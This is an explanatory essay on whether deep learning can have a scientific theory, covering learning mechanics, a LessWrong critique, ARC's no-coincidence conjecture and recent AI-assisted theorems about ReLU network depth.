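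Researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades without finding a general one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful only recently, that experiments now test ideas quickly, and that many researchers have joined from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are good reasons not to treat past failure as proof that a theory is impossible, but they don't show that the search will succeed. *Quick Paper Review*, a response on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that the field has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about.

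The models that theorists can solve are also far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to language models will take considerable time. Meanwhile, they expect "local theories" of particular parts to be useful, citing µP, methods that trace outputs to training data, and new optimisers.

The LessWrong reviewer accepts only rules like µP as a notable practical success, and says engineers could have found them by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer also reports, from conversations with engineers, that academic theory has not helped them with language models. In announcing their paper, however, Simon and colleagues said that developers now use µP in production-scale training. The toy-model criticism is weak, because deriving a rule from a toy model is itself theory. But one widely used rule is weak evidence for a claim about deep learning as a whole.

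Most people care more about what a model can do and what goals it pursues than about its sharpness or test loss. Simon and colleagues answer that science needs several levels of description. In their analogy, learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, interpretability would be the biology, and the study of behaviour would be the psychology.

They hope the physics will support the biology by testing assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that features are directions, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, that few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training might show when each assumption holds. The derivation of the calendar circles from word frequencies is a small success of this kind, but the analogy with physics and biology does not guarantee further successes.

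Meaning may be impossible to describe with equations. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats from pixel values, which is why people invented deep learning, as Simon and colleagues remark. They accept that learning mechanics can't answer questions about meaning without interpretability.

*Quick Paper Review* concludes that learning mechanics, the theory proposed in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, is much narrower than that title suggests, because it offers no hope of recovering the algorithm inside a particular network or auditing the network. This seems right, since the theory could achieve its aim of predicting losses and learning rates correctly without explaining how a given model reaches its answers.

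### Is the missing theory one of data?

One commenter on the review draws a different lesson from how little theory explains about the most advanced models. The commenter thinks deep learning theory is impressive and that its "sterility" suggests theorists are looking in the wrong place. If the theory were poor, nobody could tell whether the complexity lay in the learning process or in the data. Since the theory of the learning process is good and still explains so little about these models, the commenter concludes that the complexity is probably in the data.

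The reviewer replies that theory in 2016 was also sophisticated, and failed even more clearly. The experiment with random labels had already shown that no account of generalisation can ignore the data. Mathematical sophistication hasn't been a good guide to usefulness either. Toy models of superposition are mathematically simple, but they led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. The reviewer also asks why a theory of data should do better when theories of learning have been of little use.

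Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs to study both the data and the learner, and the evidence supports them. Experiments with random labels show that the data matter. The learner matters too, since convolutional networks generalise better than fully connected ones trained on the same images.

The commenter is still right that the theory of data lags behind. Theorists can write down the exact equation for each training step, but they have only partial descriptions of text, such as how quickly correlations between words fade with distance. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems, and hope that a few statistics of the data will capture most of what a model learns from.

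### Must there be an explanation?

The reviewer also asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, bets that one does. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, mathematicians believe without proof that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π. If 3 made up 11% instead, they would expect to find out why. A trained network predicts far better than one with random weights, and ARC thinks this must have a reason too.

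The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These are built from simple logical operations and never give two inputs the same output. Suppose a circuit acts on $3n$ bits, and no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output, so the chance that none of them does is about

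$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this is roughly $10^{-445}$. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint of manageable length makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no hint does. The hint therefore explains the coincidence, but it can fall short of a proof because the program may also accept a few circuits that lack the property. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

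*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), an earlier ARC paper, contains the bolder conjecture that every true mathematical statement has an argument that makes it plausible. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) adapts the circuit version to neural networks. It shows, under an approximation, that very wide random networks behave like random functions if their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero. The paper leaves open whether the conjecture is true.

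Sceptics suspect that some systems have no explanation of this kind. *refuting NCP*, a set of online notes, argues that the principle should hold for compressible systems but not in general. Lillicrap and Kording also doubted that an image-recognition network has a compact description.

However, ARC's claim and Lillicrap and Kording's could both be true, because ARC allows the hint to be longer than the circuit and does not require that people can understand it. A network with a trillion weights might have an explanation that a computer can check but nobody could read in a lifetime.

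An explanation might also exist but be impossible to find in the trained network's weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code for any practical amount of time reveals nothing beyond what the program does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ordinary analysis would fail on a network scrambled this way. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

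The same essay uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, to illustrate what a short description might look like. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. But recovering the weights from this description requires running the training again, which is the experiment a theory is supposed to replace. ARC tentatively proposes adding longer descriptions that take less time to run.

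So far, the evidence that ARC can find such explanations is limited. It has an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from the weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs, but this works on average over networks with random weights. For networks with structure, ARC admits in the essay that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". It also says that if its conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

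### Will AI find the theory first?

Even if a theory exists, AI systems might find it before people do. Simon and colleagues give three reasons to work on it anyway: theory is already useful, breakthroughs will probably come from human scientists working with AI rather than from AI alone, and people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The LessWrong reviewer finds this the weakest of their replies, mainly because the reviewer doubts that current theory is useful.

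Later in 2026, AI helped to prove a theorem about neural networks themselves. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) showed that two hidden layers are enough to reproduce any ReLU network exactly, however deep it is. Mathematicians had long known that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but exact reproduction is a stricter requirement.

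The problem reduces to finding the largest of $n$ numbers, because sums and differences of such maxima can express everything a ReLU network computes. A network can find the largest number with a knockout tournament, which takes two layers for four numbers, three for eight and $\log_2 n$ in general, rounded up. Hertrich and others had conjectured that no network could do it in fewer. Then a team including Brunck and Hertrich showed that two layers can find the largest of five numbers, and computer-assisted constructions extended this to twelve. The new theorem covers any $n$, and two other teams proved it at about the same time.

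Brunck and colleagues give two proofs and describe what AI contributed to each. In the more abstract proof, people devised the strategy, and ChatGPT models proved one lemma and supplied the main device for another. In the other, people provided the outline, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases, found patterns and proposed the constructions behind two lemmas. Claude also translated this proof into the proof-checking language Lean with minimal human help.

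Depth can still be useful in practice despite the theorem. As written, the second proof adds up $n!\,2^{n-2}$ pieces, or about 929 million for ten numbers, plus some further terms. For the same ten numbers, a tournament needs four layers but only a few dozen neurons.

Depth can also make learning possible. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) studied a target function built from products of two inputs, then four, then eight, and so on. A deep network can learn the products of two inputs and multiply them to get the products of four. They proved that such a network learns the target efficiently, whereas networks with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate it as the number of inputs grows. The negative result assumes smooth activation functions, moderate weights and a limited number of neurons, so it doesn't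 contradict the two-layer theorem. Their deep network also learns one layer and one weight at a time, unlike networks in ordinary training.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes another collaboration. In August 2026, Lorist and Schwenninger published a solution to Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices. They credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding a promising lead, and said they developed and verified the final proof themselves.

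These collaborations fit the April prediction that people would work with AI. But they all began with a precise question, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Learning mechanics, by contrast, still lacks an agreed definition of a feature and an exact statement of the Discretization Hypothesis. Much of the work is deciding what to measure and which approximations to trust, and researchers have to test the results by experiment.

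Ning and co-workers showed that AI agents can already improve training programs by trial and error, so that part of the work may not stay with people either. The prediction that human experts will remain involved could therefore prove wrong before there is a theory.

The argument from oversight applies no matter who discovers the theory. A computer can certify a proof that nobody understands, so people could have a correct theory of deep learning and still be unable to use it to judge an AI system for themselves. ARC is willing to accept this because it wants explanations that computers can use to detect dangerous behaviour, whether or not people can follow them.
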